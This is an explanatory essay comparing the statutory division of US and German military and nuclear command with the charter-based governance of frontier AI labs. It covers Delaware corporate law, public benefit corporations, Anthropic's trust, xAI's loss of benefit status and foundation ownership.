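# Why private ownership of AI labs weakens statutory divisions of power

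## How law divides military command, and how a company divides power

Power is divided when no single person or group can take a decisive action alone. Democracies divide power over their armed forces by constitution and by statute. A statute is a law that a legislature passes and that the people it binds cannot change by themselves. For example, a colonel who commands a tank brigade does not approve the money for the tanks and cannot rewrite the rules on who may order them to move.

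Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also divide power, but through private documents. Instead of leaving the choice of directors entirely to ordinary stockholders, OpenAI gives a large say to a nonprofit foundation, and Anthropic gives one to a trust. These arrangements rest on corporate charters, classes of stock, trust agreements and contracts, which owners and boards can often change.

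People compare military command with control of AI labs because they worry that insiders (founders, executives or employees) could use a lab's AI for personal or factional ends. A general who wants to seize power needs thousands of soldiers to go along, while someone with sole control of a very capable AI system might need far fewer people. People disagree about how much the legal difference between the military and a company matters.

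### Congress, the president and the chain of command

The US Constitution splits military power between Congress and the president. Article I, Section 8 gives Congress the power to declare war, raise and support armies, provide and maintain a navy, and make the rules that govern both forces (Justia, *The War Power*). Article II makes the president commander in chief. The president therefore commands forces that exist only because Congress created them and pays for them.

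Congress may not appropriate money for the army for longer than two years. The navy clause has no such limit. The difference goes back to a widespread mistrust of peacetime armies among the founding generation, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 1* describes. Since the whole House of Representatives faces election every two years, each new House gets a chance to refuse the money. Just Security's *The Constitution’s Forgotten Term Limit on Military Power* (2026) calls the clause the military's term limit, because no single Congress can fund a standing army indefinitely. In practice the limit has weakened. The executive branch reads it as letting the Army buy equipment with appropriations that last longer than two years, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Army Clause, Part 3* explains. The limit therefore applies mainly to pay and running costs.

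Neither the president nor any officer can change these clauses. An amendment normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states, and the president has no formal part in it.

Congress set the chain of command below the president in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. Under section 162 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, in the *Combatant commands* provisions, the chain runs from the president to the secretary of defense, and from the secretary to the commander of a combatant command. A combatant command, such as U.S. Central Command, is a headquarters with a broad, continuing mission and forces from several services.

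The Army, Navy and other services are outside that line. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes their job as "organizing, training and equipping forces" and then providing them to the combatant commands. Under section 162, the civilian secretaries of the military departments assign forces to those commands as the secretary of defense directs, and each department keeps the forces it has not assigned. The secretary of defense must authorize any transfer of forces out of a combatant command, under procedures the president has approved. These rules separate the general who builds the Army's brigades from the commander who can send them to war, so no single officer can do both.

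The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, is also outside the chain of command. Section 163 lets the president route communications through the chairman and lets the secretary of defense assign the chairman to oversee the combatant commands, but this assignment "does not confer any command authority". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) describes the chairman as an intermediary who transmits orders between the secretary and the commanders. Section 164 also limits the president's choice of combatant commanders to officers with a specialty in joint operations and a full tour in a joint post, though the president may waive this in the national interest.

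The statute is better at stopping a general who acts alone than a president who does. Section 162 opens its chain of command with the words "Unless otherwise directed by the President", so the president can reroute it. The secretary of defense is a link in that chain, but nothing in section 162 lets the secretary block a lawful presidential order. The main check on the president is Congress, which controls funding and sets rules.

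### Separating the holder of a weapon from its user

The Goldwater-Nichols Act sets out who gives military orders. Forty years earlier, Congress took a different approach to the atomic bomb and gave custody of it to people who could not use it.

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission of five members, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. Section 9 required the president to transfer all the government's atomic weapons and weapon parts to the Commission. President Harry Truman did so on December 31, 1946, by an executive order whose text PocketLaw reproduces. Section 5 made the Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country, and section 6 made it a crime to build or acquire an atomic weapon without the Commission's authorization.

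The Commission could produce bombs only with the president's express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year. The armed forces received weapons only when the president directed the Commission to deliver them "for such use as he deems necessary in the interest of national defense". If a liaison committee of Army and Navy representatives objected to a Commission decision, it could appeal to the service secretaries, and either secretary could take the objection to the president, whose decision was final.

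So the Commission held the bombs that the Air Force's bombers would carry, and only the president could bring the two together. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, an essay on the history website The President and the Bomb, points out that this gave the president control over use in practice, since the military could not use weapons it did not physically have. The act dealt only with custody. The same site's page on the *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* stresses that the act contained no rule on who may order a nuclear strike. That rule first appeared in September 1948 in a National Security Council paper, NSC-30, which reserved the decision to the president as a matter of policy, not statute. The White House was therefore wrong when it told the press in November 1950 that "by law" only the president could authorize the bomb's use.

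Full civilian custody lasted only a few years. The military repeatedly asked for the weapons, citing readiness, and Truman mostly refused. In April 1951, with Chinese and Soviet forces massing near Korea, he told the Commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, that some bombs would go to the Air Force. A Department of Energy history treats this decision as the end of exclusive civilian control. Truman never let the military have more than nine complete weapons, but President Dwight Eisenhower let it have most of the rest.

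In 1961 White House aide Sam Belk forwarded a Commission paper on the custody of nuclear weapons to the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy (*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*). According to the paper, Eisenhower authorized the transfer of nuclear components in June 1953 to match the non-nuclear parts that the military already held. A 1955 directive then kept some of the dispersed weapons in the Commission's custody. In 1956 the Commission agreed that military officers could serve as its "custodians", which came close to giving up civilian custody. By 1960 less than 10 percent of the stockpile remained under the Commission's control. The Commission wanted to keep custody, so its account is not neutral, and Belk thought the paper made the case poorly. But *The President and the Bomb* also puts 90 percent of the stockpile in military hands by January 1961.

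Presidents did all this without asking Congress to abolish the separation. They used the power to direct deliveries that Congress had written into the law. Sealed-pit weapons also weakened the separation, because their nuclear core is built into the bomb and a civilian agency could no longer hold the core while the military held the casing. Exceptions can weaken any statutory division, but the one in the 1946 act could be used only by the president, so the Air Force could not take the bombs on its own authority and the Commission could not vote to become a nuclear force.

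### Germany's Basic Law

Germany's constitution, the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, divides command differently, by transferring it from one person to another in wartime. Article 65a gives peacetime command of the armed forces to the minister of defence, and Article 115b transfers it to the chancellor once a "state of defence" takes effect. Under Article 115a, the chancellor cannot bring that about alone. The government must apply to the Bundestag, the elected chamber, which must agree by two-thirds of the votes cast and at least a majority of all its members, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, must consent. An exception applies when an armed attack is already under way and the competent bodies cannot decide at once. Article 87a requires the budget to show the size and basic organization of the forces, and it allows their use for purposes other than defence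 only where the Basic Law expressly permits it. Changing any of these articles takes two-thirds of both chambers under Article 79. The German text leaves the head of government less room to rearrange command than the American one does, because both the transfer and its trigger are in the constitution itself.

### What a Delaware company is made of

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations, and one state statute, the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, supplies the frame for both.

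Founders create a company by filing a charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation, with the state. Under section 102 of the Delaware Code, the charter must give only the company's name, registered office, purpose and the stock it may issue, along with a few formalities. The purpose can be simply "any lawful act or activity". Founders may also define or limit the powers of directors and stockholders in almost any way that does not break Delaware law, and they may require a supermajority, meaning a vote threshold above one half, for any decision they choose. A charter can therefore contain a strict division of power or none at all. The company can amend the charter later, by default with a board resolution and a majority vote of the stock under section 242.

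A company's bylaws cannot contradict its charter. They set working rules, such as the number of directors and how the company chooses its officers. Stockholders can change the bylaws, and the charter can give the board the same power.

The board of directors runs the company, or others run it under the board's direction. Section 141 sets few conditions on who the directors are. There must be at least one, and each must be a human being. By default, a majority of the directors is a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so on a board of five, three can meet and two can carry the vote. Section 142 adds that one person may hold any number of offices unless the charter or bylaws forbid it. Congress specified in Goldwater-Nichols the career an officer must have had before taking a combatant command, but Delaware would let one person be the sole director, chief executive and only stockholder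 of a company that trains frontier models.

Stockholders own the company and choose the board. Under section 212 of the Delaware Code, each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director with or without cause. A charter may depart from this by creating classes of stock with their own voting and economic rights, and section 151 allows a class to have full, limited or no voting rights. At Fox Corporation, for example, Class B holders have one vote per share and Class A holders generally have none, according to a Delaware court opinion.

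A class of shareholders may also have the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. Anthropic's lawyers used this tool when they gave a trust special Class T stock with the power to elect directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who worked on the design, explain it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

Share classes let someone control a company without paying for most of it. A controlling holder is a person or group with enough votes to decide most stockholder matters. Delaware's test, in section 144, is somewhat wider and doesn't depend on how much money the holder has in the company. It covers anyone who has a majority of the votes, the right to put chosen nominees into a majority of board seats, or at least a third of the votes plus enough managerial authority to give them equivalent power.

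Fiduciary duties limit what directors and controlling stockholders can do. These are legal duties to act loyally and carefully for the company and its stockholders. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide, explains that loyalty forbids directors from putting their own interests ahead of the company's or making the company break the law for profit. Care means making informed decisions.

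Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made in good faith and with due care, even if it turns out badly. Directors usually breach the duty only through gross negligence, and a company's charter may free them from paying damages for carelessness, though never for disloyalty. In 2025, Delaware amended section 144 of its corporation law to protect many deals with a controlling stockholder from challenge if disinterested directors or disinterested stockholders approve them through a set procedure.

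These duties restrain an executive who wants to loot the company, but they do less to restrain one who wants to misuse its AI. Directors owe them to the company and its stockholders, not to the public. A court would therefore examine whether the directors were loyal and informed rather than whether one person should have had that much power.

Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC) partly addresses the criticism that companies serve only their owners. It is a for-profit company, but section 365 of the Delaware Code requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit stated in its charter. Morley and colleagues report that the public benefit in Anthropic's charter is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

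Enforcement is limited. Under section 365, directors expressly owe no duty to outsiders on account of those outsiders' interests. Only stockholders can sue over the balancing, and section 367 requires them to hold together at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Someone injured by a lab's model cannot bring this claim, though they may have others. The company must give its stockholders a statement every two years on how well it has promoted the benefit, but it need not publish that statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

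A recent case shows how much freedom the public benefit corporation (PBC) form gives a board. MPower Financing, a Delaware PBC that was short of cash, accepted a rescue from two of its lenders that would let them raise their combined holding from about 25 percent of the common stock to nearly 85 percent. Other stockholders sued. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available. Greco and Guarnera (*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, 2026) report that on July 29, 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that PBC directors have no such single-minded obligation and dismissed the case.

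The stockholders conceded that the directors who approved the deal were independent and challenged only the search for a better price, so the court did not have to decide how closely to review the directors' balancing of interests. Under the ruling, an AI lab's board may refuse the highest bidder because of the mission. But the ruling also protects any other balance the directors strike, as long as they are informed and disinterested. The PBC form gives directors more freedom from stockholders without giving anyone outside the company a power to refuse.

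### Custody, provision and command inside a lab

In the military, different parties hold a dangerous system, supply the means to use it, and decide on its use. A lab also has to perform these three functions.

| Function | United States military | Frontier AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | Under the 1946 act, a civilian commission held the nuclear weapons | The company holds the model weights, on its own or rented computers |
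| Provision | Congress votes money; the services train and equip forces | Investors and cloud companies supply money and computers; managers hire staff |
| Command | President, secretary of defense, combatant commander | The board, or executives acting under it, decide on training and release |
| Source of the split | Constitution and statute | Charter, bylaws, contracts and internal policy |

The lab differs most in custody. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run it. The company owns the weights, and its own employees guard them. Management may sensibly require two people to approve any access, but it could also lift that rule. A lab version of the 1946 act would place the weights with a separate body that released them only on a third party's instruction. Delaware law does not require this. The Anthropic trust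 does not work this way either in the account by Morley and colleagues, which lists the trustees' powers as electing directors, receiving advance notice of certain board actions and requesting information.

Even a determined attempt to imitate the 1946 act would face two difficulties. First, someone can tell that a bomb has been delivered by counting those left in the vault, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Second, a guard with a bomb had no aircraft to drop it from, but the computers that store a model may well be able to run it, so a custodian of weights can be very close to being a user.

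On the surface, provision looks more like the military case. Training and running a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialized chips, and labs rent many of them from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A lab that runs out of money has to go back to investors, much as the Army has to go back to Congress. But investors want a return, and have no particular reason to ask who inside the lab can give the model orders. A cloud company's power to cut off a lab depends on its contract, and some cloud companies are also large investors in the labs they supply. A lab that earned enough to cover its costs would escape the investors' check entirely, which no army can do under the two-year clause. Labs also depend on their staff, who can quit.

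The board controls training and release by default, since section 141 puts all of the company's business under its direction. The statute requires the directors themselves to take certain decisions, such as proposing a charter amendment to the stockholders, but they may leave decisions about training or releasing a model to the chief executive. That executive may also be a director and hold a large block of votes. The nearest military equivalent would be a member of Congress who voted on the Army's budget while running the Pentagon. Article I, Section 6 of the Constitution forbids that by barring anyone who holds a federal office from sitting in Congress. Delaware law has no such bar, so a company that wants one has to write it into its charter or bylaws.

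## The view that owners can undo any division they live under

A rule that a company writes into its own charter lasts until the company takes it out. For some critics, this makes private divisions of power a poor substitute for statutory ones. The argument has three steps:

1. A division of power restrains people only if they cannot change it by themselves.
2. In a company, the board and the holders of enough votes can change the charter, the bylaws and most contracts, and these are the people the division should restrain.
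3. A company's division of power therefore lasts only as long as they want it.

Owners don't have to use this power for it to matter. A trustee or director who knows that stockholders can abolish the post may avoid ever opposing them. The arrangement would then look sound from outside, although nobody had tested it.

Critics of the labs hold versions of this view for different reasons. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against OpenAI's first restructuring plan, judged the final terms a substantial improvement. But in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), it objected that two-thirds of the stockholders could remove directors whom the nonprofit had appointed, because "any shareholder firing power weakens the nonprofit’s control of the PBC". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, concludes that citizens who think AI seriously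 threatens society "should not leave it to private ordering to solve the problem". Private ordering means rules that private parties make for themselves. Two law professors, Fan and Nguyen, compare OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and propose that corporate law require AI startups to have a safety committee on the board. A board could not dissolve a committee required by law, as it can one it set up voluntarily.

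Legislatures can change statutes too, of course. The claim is that the people a statute binds need the agreement of outsiders to do it. The two systems differ on six points:

| Question | US military command | Frontier AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | Congress, or the Constitution's framers and the states | Founders, investors and their lawyers |
| Who may change it? | Congress, normally with the president; for the Constitution, Congress and the states | The board and a set share of the votes |
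| Does the public see the change? | Yes for a statute, not always for an order under it | Charter amendments are on file with the state; contracts and internal policies often stay private |
| Who can sue? | Very few people | Mainly stockholders, sometimes only large ones |
| What does a breach cost? | Possible court-martial or prosecution | Possible court order or damages, with wide protection for directors |
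| Can the body move to another legal home? | No | Yes, by default with a majority vote |

The military's division of powers is not stronger than a company's on every point. Courts have mostly declined to decide lawsuits by members of Congress over war powers, so a large stockholder may get a case heard more easily than a senator. Presidents can also give secret orders under a public statute. The argument depends mainly on who may change the rule and whether the organization it binds can leave its jurisdiction.

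### Changing a Delaware charter

Section 242 of the Delaware Code lets a company amend almost anything in its charter, including its purpose and the rights of each class of stock. The new text only has to be something a new company could lawfully adopt. By default, an amendment needs a majority of all outstanding voting stock, so not voting has the same effect as voting against. After the vote, the company files a certificate with the state, and the change takes effect without the approval of a judge, regulator or legislator.

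Only the board can start this process, but a majority holder can normally remove the directors and choose others. Under section 228, unless the charter forbids it, holders with enough votes can act without a meeting by signing a written consent. They don't have to warn the other stockholders, and the company tells them afterward. Many listed companies forbid written consent in their charters, so a change there takes a meeting and advance notice.

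Section 242 also protects against a bare majority in two ways. If an amendment would harm the special rights of one class of stock, a majority of that class must approve it separately, even if the class normally has no vote. And if the charter requires a supermajority for some action, only the same supermajority can alter that requirement. In a 2024 case about Fox and Snap, Delaware's Supreme Court held that a class gets the first protection only when an amendment changes a right that the charter attaches to that class in particular.

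### One holder with 510 votes

Suppose a lab's chief executive holds 510 of its 1,000 votes. The charter requires an outside safety panel to approve each new model, and the chief executive wants to get rid of the panel.

An ordinary amendment requires 501 votes. If the directors refuse to propose it, the chief executive signs a consent that removes them all and appoints friends, who recommend the amendment, and then signs a second consent to approve it. With the papers ready, this could take a day, and the other 490 votes would make no difference. A charter can slow this down by giving directors staggered terms, since stockholders can then normally remove them only for cause.

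Now suppose that a trust owns 100 of the other 490 votes as a separate class, with the right to elect two of the five directors. To abolish that right, the chief executive needs 501 votes overall and 51 of the trust's 100, so the trust can block the change. But the class vote protects only the trust's own rights, which don't include the safety panel, so the chief executive can still delete the panel with 501 votes. The chief executive could also get around the class vote by merging the lab into a new company with a different charter, because a Delaware merger does not by default require a separate vote of each class. A careful lawyer would therefore extend the trust's class vote to mergers.

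An 85 percent threshold for deleting the panel is much stronger, because the chief executive then needs 850 votes and must win over 340 of the other 490. Any group with 151 votes can block the change. Lowering the threshold also takes 850 votes, so the chief executive cannot lower it first with 501.

| Change | Votes needed, if everyone votes | Can the 510-vote holder do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
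| Ordinary charter clause | 501 of 1,000 | Yes, with a willing board |
| Special right of a 100-vote class | 501 of 1,000, and 51 of the 100 | No |
| Clause with an 85% threshold | 850 of 1,000 | No |
| US statute | 218 of 435 representatives, 51 of 100 senators (usually 60 to end debate) and the president's signature; or 290 and 67 over a veto | Not applicable |
| US Constitution | 290 representatives and 67 senators, then 38 of 50 states | Not applicable |

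The 85 percent rule requires a larger share of votes than any rule Congress faces, so a majority of owners cannot always rewrite a charter. The better argument for the view is that company votes are for sale and stockholders tend to want the same thing. A chief executive who is 340 votes short can buy shares, or the board can issue new voting stock to friendly investors if the charter allows it, whereas a president who is short of votes in the Senate cannot lawfully buy seats. If a new investor offers a very good price on condition that the safety panel is removed, 85 percent of stockholders may well agree, and the people the panel was protecting have no vote.

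Delaware's corporation law is harder to amend than the charters it governs. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, which made a technical change to section 242 in 2026, records the agreement of two-thirds of all members elected to each house, or 28 of 41 representatives and 14 of 21 senators. Section 242 itself lets 501 votes in 1,000 change a company's purpose.

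### Leaving public benefit status, and suing over it

PBC status used to have more protection than other charter terms. When the Delaware General Assembly created the form in 2013, it set special voting rules for adopting or dropping the status and gave some stockholders appraisal rights, which let them have a court value their shares and receive that amount in cash. A company needed approval from two-thirds of its voting stock to drop the status. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still included a section on the required votes. The legislature removed those rules in 2020, and the same section of the current Delaware Code covers only mergers involving nonprofits.

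A Delaware company can now stop being a PBC by an ordinary section 242 amendment, unless its charter requires a larger vote. In the example above, the threshold fell from 667 votes to 501, so the chief executive, who had needed 157 other votes, now needs none. The revision also made it easier to become a PBC, and some companies may have chosen the form because they could leave it. That trade is reasonable for an ordinary business, but it makes PBC status a weak promise to outsiders.

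The legislature also narrowed stockholders' right to sue over how a PBC balances interests. In the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), the ownership threshold applied to derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf. The current section 367 applies it to any suit over the balancing, so small holders cannot avoid it by suing on their own behalf.

The threshold prevents many more stockholders from bringing a case before a company lists its shares than after. In an unlisted lab worth $500 billion, stockholders need 2 percent of the stock, or $10 billion, to bring a case. If the same lab is listed, $2 million of stock is enough.

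They would have trouble winning. Under section 365, an informed and disinterested balancing decision fails only if no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director conflicted, so a director with a large fortune in a lab's shares can vote for faster releases and still count as disinterested. If there is no conflict, a charter's waiver of damages can cover a failure to balance, because that failure is not disloyalty unless the charter makes it so. By contrast, a colonel who moved a brigade without authority could face a court-martial.

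### Moving to another state

The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its internal affairs, wherever it has its offices. Owners who dislike a state's rules can reincorporate the company in another state. Under section 266 of the Delaware Code, a company can become a corporation of another state if its board passes a resolution and the holders of a majority of its outstanding voting stock approve. Until 2022, this kind of conversion required a unanimous vote. A charter can set a stricter requirement, as it can for other changes, but it must mention this kind of conversion.

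This can happen fast. In early 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's $55 billion pay package at the carmaker Tesla. The following week his brain-implant company, Neuralink, finished moving its incorporation from Delaware to Nevada and notified its shareholders, as Fortune (2024) reported. In 2025 Delaware's Supreme Court made such moves harder to challenge. It reviewed the travel company TripAdvisor's planned move to Nevada under the lenient business judgment rule, even though the company had a controlling shareholder and Nevada offered directors more protection from lawsuits.

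Companies can also influence a state's laws by threatening to leave. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Summary of Recent Changes to Delaware, Nevada, and Texas Corporate Law* (2025) links Delaware's 2025 easing of its rules on controlling-stockholder deals to a growing number of companies moving elsewhere after court decisions they disliked. Delaware wants to keep these companies because it earns a large part of its revenue from incorporation. So even a statute can be a weak restraint if the people it binds can choose among fifty legislatures, whereas the US Army cannot escape the two-year limit on its funding by moving to another state.

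### How xAI dropped its public benefit status

xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, is the clearest example among the large labs. The Nevada Secretary of State's *Filing History* (2023) dates its formation to March 9, 2023. It was a benefit corporation, Nevada's counterpart to the PBC, with the stated aim of having "a material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, state law required xAI to have an outsider assess its record every year and to publish a report.

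xAI gave up the status in May 2024, about fourteen months after its founding. Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time, having accused it of betraying its nonprofit mission. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays a CNBC report, traces the change to records at the Nevada secretary of state's office. Anyone could have looked them up, but the news came out only the following year. For months, then, people could go on describing xAI as a benefit corporation when it no longer was one.

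In March 2025 xAI bought the owner of the social network X, and in February 2026 Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its stock market listing, describes both deals as "between entities under common control". Philyaw and Curriden (2026), in *Dallas Dealmaker Co-Leads Earth-Shattering $1.25T SpaceX Merger*, put xAI's value at $250 billion and cite a Bloomberg report that Nevada filings name SpaceX as xAI's "managing member", meaning an owner that runs a limited liability company directly. Whoever controls SpaceX therefore controls xAI, and xAI's own governing documents now hardly matter.

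SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024. It listed in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026). Its Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares ten, and the Class B holders elect a majority of the board. Fortune's *SpaceX finally files IPO prospectus* (2026) reported that Musk had about 85 percent of the votes before the listing. He was also chief executive and chairman. His share of the votes would be well above the two-thirds that Texas law requires for a charter amendment unless the charter sets another figure.

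Other stockholders can do little in court. Fortune (2026) reported that a SpaceX bylaw bars anyone with less than 3 percent of the shares from bringing a derivative suit. A 3 percent stake is worth about $53 billion at the listing valuation. Another bylaw sends many disputes to binding arbitration. Under the Texas rules that SpaceX adopted, stockholders who sue a director must also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.

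This history supports all three steps of the argument, but xAI was an easy case because one person controlled it and its benefit status gave no outsider a veto. The history is much weaker evidence about a lab whose owners disagree, or one where a trust or foundation has to consent.

### Investors and insiders

People who say that "owners" can undo a division of power may be worried that investors could push a lab to trade safety for profit, or that insiders could use its AI for their own ends. These dangers need separate treatment because investors' votes and lawsuits are among the few checks on a chief executive, so a rule that weakens investors can leave an insider freer to misuse the AI.

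Much of the thinking about protecting a company's mission deals only with investors. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies shed their social commitments. In their model, a bidder offers to buy a company and run it more profitably but less responsibly. Each small shareholder knows that one vote will not decide the outcome, feels little responsibility for it, and sells. Boards anticipate this and pursue profit themselves to keep control. The remedies Hart and Zingales discuss include protective charter clauses, shares with unequal votes and boards modeled on charitable foundations. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out, all of them shift power from shareholders to the board or a controlling holder. SpaceX has shares with unequal votes, so no investor can remove Musk.

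In the 1,000-vote company too, a high threshold protects whatever is already in the charter, good or bad. An 85 percent threshold would keep a venture fund with the 510 votes from scrapping the safety panel. But if the threshold covers every clause about control of the models, a founder with 200 votes can block any amendment to those clauses, including one that would limit the founder's own access to the model weights.

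In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, whose abstract LexBlog reproduces, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School argue that OpenAI and Anthropic raise money from investors and then let "self-appointed individuals" decide how much profit to give up for the mission. By their account, only the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had tried this before, and the guardians of its mission hurt investors and set back the mission itself. Fried and Reiter are mainly defending investors, and a single ice cream company is thin evidence about AI labs. Still, guardians who choose their own successors and answer to nobody concentrate a great deal of power in a small group, which a division of power should prevent.

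*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers whom a lab pays partly in equity and cannot easily replace, and who may have no votes. OpenAI's staff sold shares in February 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, so they had a lot to lose if the lab slowed down. The chapter suggests, explicitly as speculation, that staff and Microsoft used this kind of leverage to reverse the OpenAI board's 2023 firing of Sam Altman, the chief executive. If so, the argument's second step is too narrow, because a group can overturn a board's decision without amending anything.

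Superstakeholders can also restrain an insider, since a chief executive who needs the staff cannot ignore a threat by most of them to leave. That check weakens as AI takes over more of the staff's work. A chief executive with direct access to the weights could also misuse a model without changing the charter, and a stockholder vote or a lawsuit would probably come too late. A two-person rule for access to the weights may protect against this better than an 85 percent threshold, provided the chief executive cannot lift the rule.

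## The view that a company can bind its owners

The best reason to doubt that a charter can restrain owners is that company votes can be bought. A founder can avoid this problem by giving a veto to someone who has no financial reason to sell it. The lawyers who designed Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) took this approach. According to Morley and colleagues, the trust's shares carry almost no claim on the company's money, and its trustees must use their votes for a stated purpose.

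Suppose a trust holds one extra share in the lab with 1,000 votes, and the charter requires the trust's consent before anyone can abolish the safety panel, change the share's rights, merge the company or move it to another state. The chief executive can't do any of these things with 510 votes, or even with all 1,000, unless the trust agrees. Issuing new ordinary shares doesn't help, because the trust's share votes as a separate class. The trustees would breach their duties if they sold their consent for personal gain. The chief executive has to persuade them, get them replaced or find a gap in the charter.

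People who hold this view agree with the critics that a rule restrains only those who cannot change it by themselves, but they deny that company law always lets owners change a company's rules on their own.

### Why a founder would want to be bound

Founders may accept such a veto because a promise is worth more when they can't take it back. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) set out this argument in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling. Employees are more loyal if they trust a company to keep them on, but once they are loyal, the company could raise its profit by laying them off. Employees can foresee this, so they have more reason to believe an owner who will still be around to face the consequences, or one who can't keep the profit from breaking the promise.

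A lab has the same problem with safety. It might promise recruits that it will hold back a dangerous model. The promise is easy to keep until the lab has such a model and could earn billions from it, and by then the recruits have spent years there. If stockholders can cancel the promise then, a sensible recruit gives it little weight at the start, and so does a customer who plans to build a business on the lab's models.

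Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders thought safety and commercial success went together, and wanted a legal structure that committed the company to safety while letting investors profit. When it announced the trust, Anthropic also argued that customers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how it affects them, but the general public cannot, and that AI could do the public enormous harm. Its PBC status did not make its directors answerable to the public, so the company created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", which it expected to deal mainly with extreme events and stay out of daily business.

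Neither account offers evidence that staff or customers chose Anthropic because of the trust. The harder problem is making such a promise last when it costs a lot of money. In November 2026, after Anthropic had filed to list its shares, Frazier (2026) was still discussing this problem with Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School in the podcast episode *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*.

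### The tools, and who can undo them

Founders have at least six ways to make a division of power hard to change.

| Tool | How it works | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Class of stock with a veto | The charter lists changes that need a separate vote of the class, including its own abolition | A majority of the class, with the board and the other stockholders |
| Supermajority | The charter requires, say, 85% of votes for a change | The board and holders of the same 85% |
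| Purpose trust | Trustees hold shares or money for a stated purpose | Whoever the trust deed names |
| Nonprofit parent | A nonprofit holds a controlling stake or appoints the directors | The nonprofit's board, often under a public supervisor |
| Golden share | The holder of a single share can veto listed decisions | The holder, by consenting or giving up the share |
| Agreement with a public official | The company promises an official to keep certain rules, and a court can enforce the promise | The company and the official, or the official's successor |

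A veto attached to a class of stock is a reliable check only if the holder is independent. A venture fund can sell its shares or trade its consent for a better price, so lawyers who want a lasting veto usually give the class to a trust or a nonprofit. A supermajority rule doesn't require such a holder, and it can even let stockholders override one. Under Anthropic's design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

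In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue trustees who neglect their duties. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so its deed must specify who can sue. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic's trust agreement gives this right to the company, which the trustees are supposed to oversee, and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The agreement gives no such right to members of the public who think the trustees are neglecting their duties.

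Nobody owns a nonprofit, so a nonprofit parent has no stockholders who can vote to cash in. This option is limited in the United States. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) explain in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* that a 1969 tax law stops private foundations from owning more than 20 percent of the voting shares in any business. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey is a rare surviving exception.

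Legally, a golden share is a class of stock with one share in it. Governments hold the best-known examples. Britain kept golden shares in several companies it privatized in the 1980s, and the US government took one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. An election can change how a government votes its share.

An agreement with a public official, such as those OpenAI made with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in 2025, brings in someone the owners did not choose and cannot remove. It is still weaker than a statute because one official can agree to relax it without asking a legislature.

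### Companies that foundations own

The longest record of founders binding later owners comes from Northern Europe, especially Denmark. Founders there do it through industrial foundations, which are nonprofits that hold controlling stakes in ordinary companies. A founder usually creates the foundation late in life and, under Danish law, cannot take the shares back. By Hansmann and Thomsen's count, such foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg, which the Carlsberg Foundation has controlled since 1882.

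Most of these foundations' boards choose their own members, who receive fixed pay and can't be voted out by stockholders. Earlier studies summarized by Hansmann and Thomsen found that foundation-owned companies were roughly as profitable as comparable companies with ordinary owners, although standard theory predicts that they will do badly because nobody with money at stake is watching the managers.

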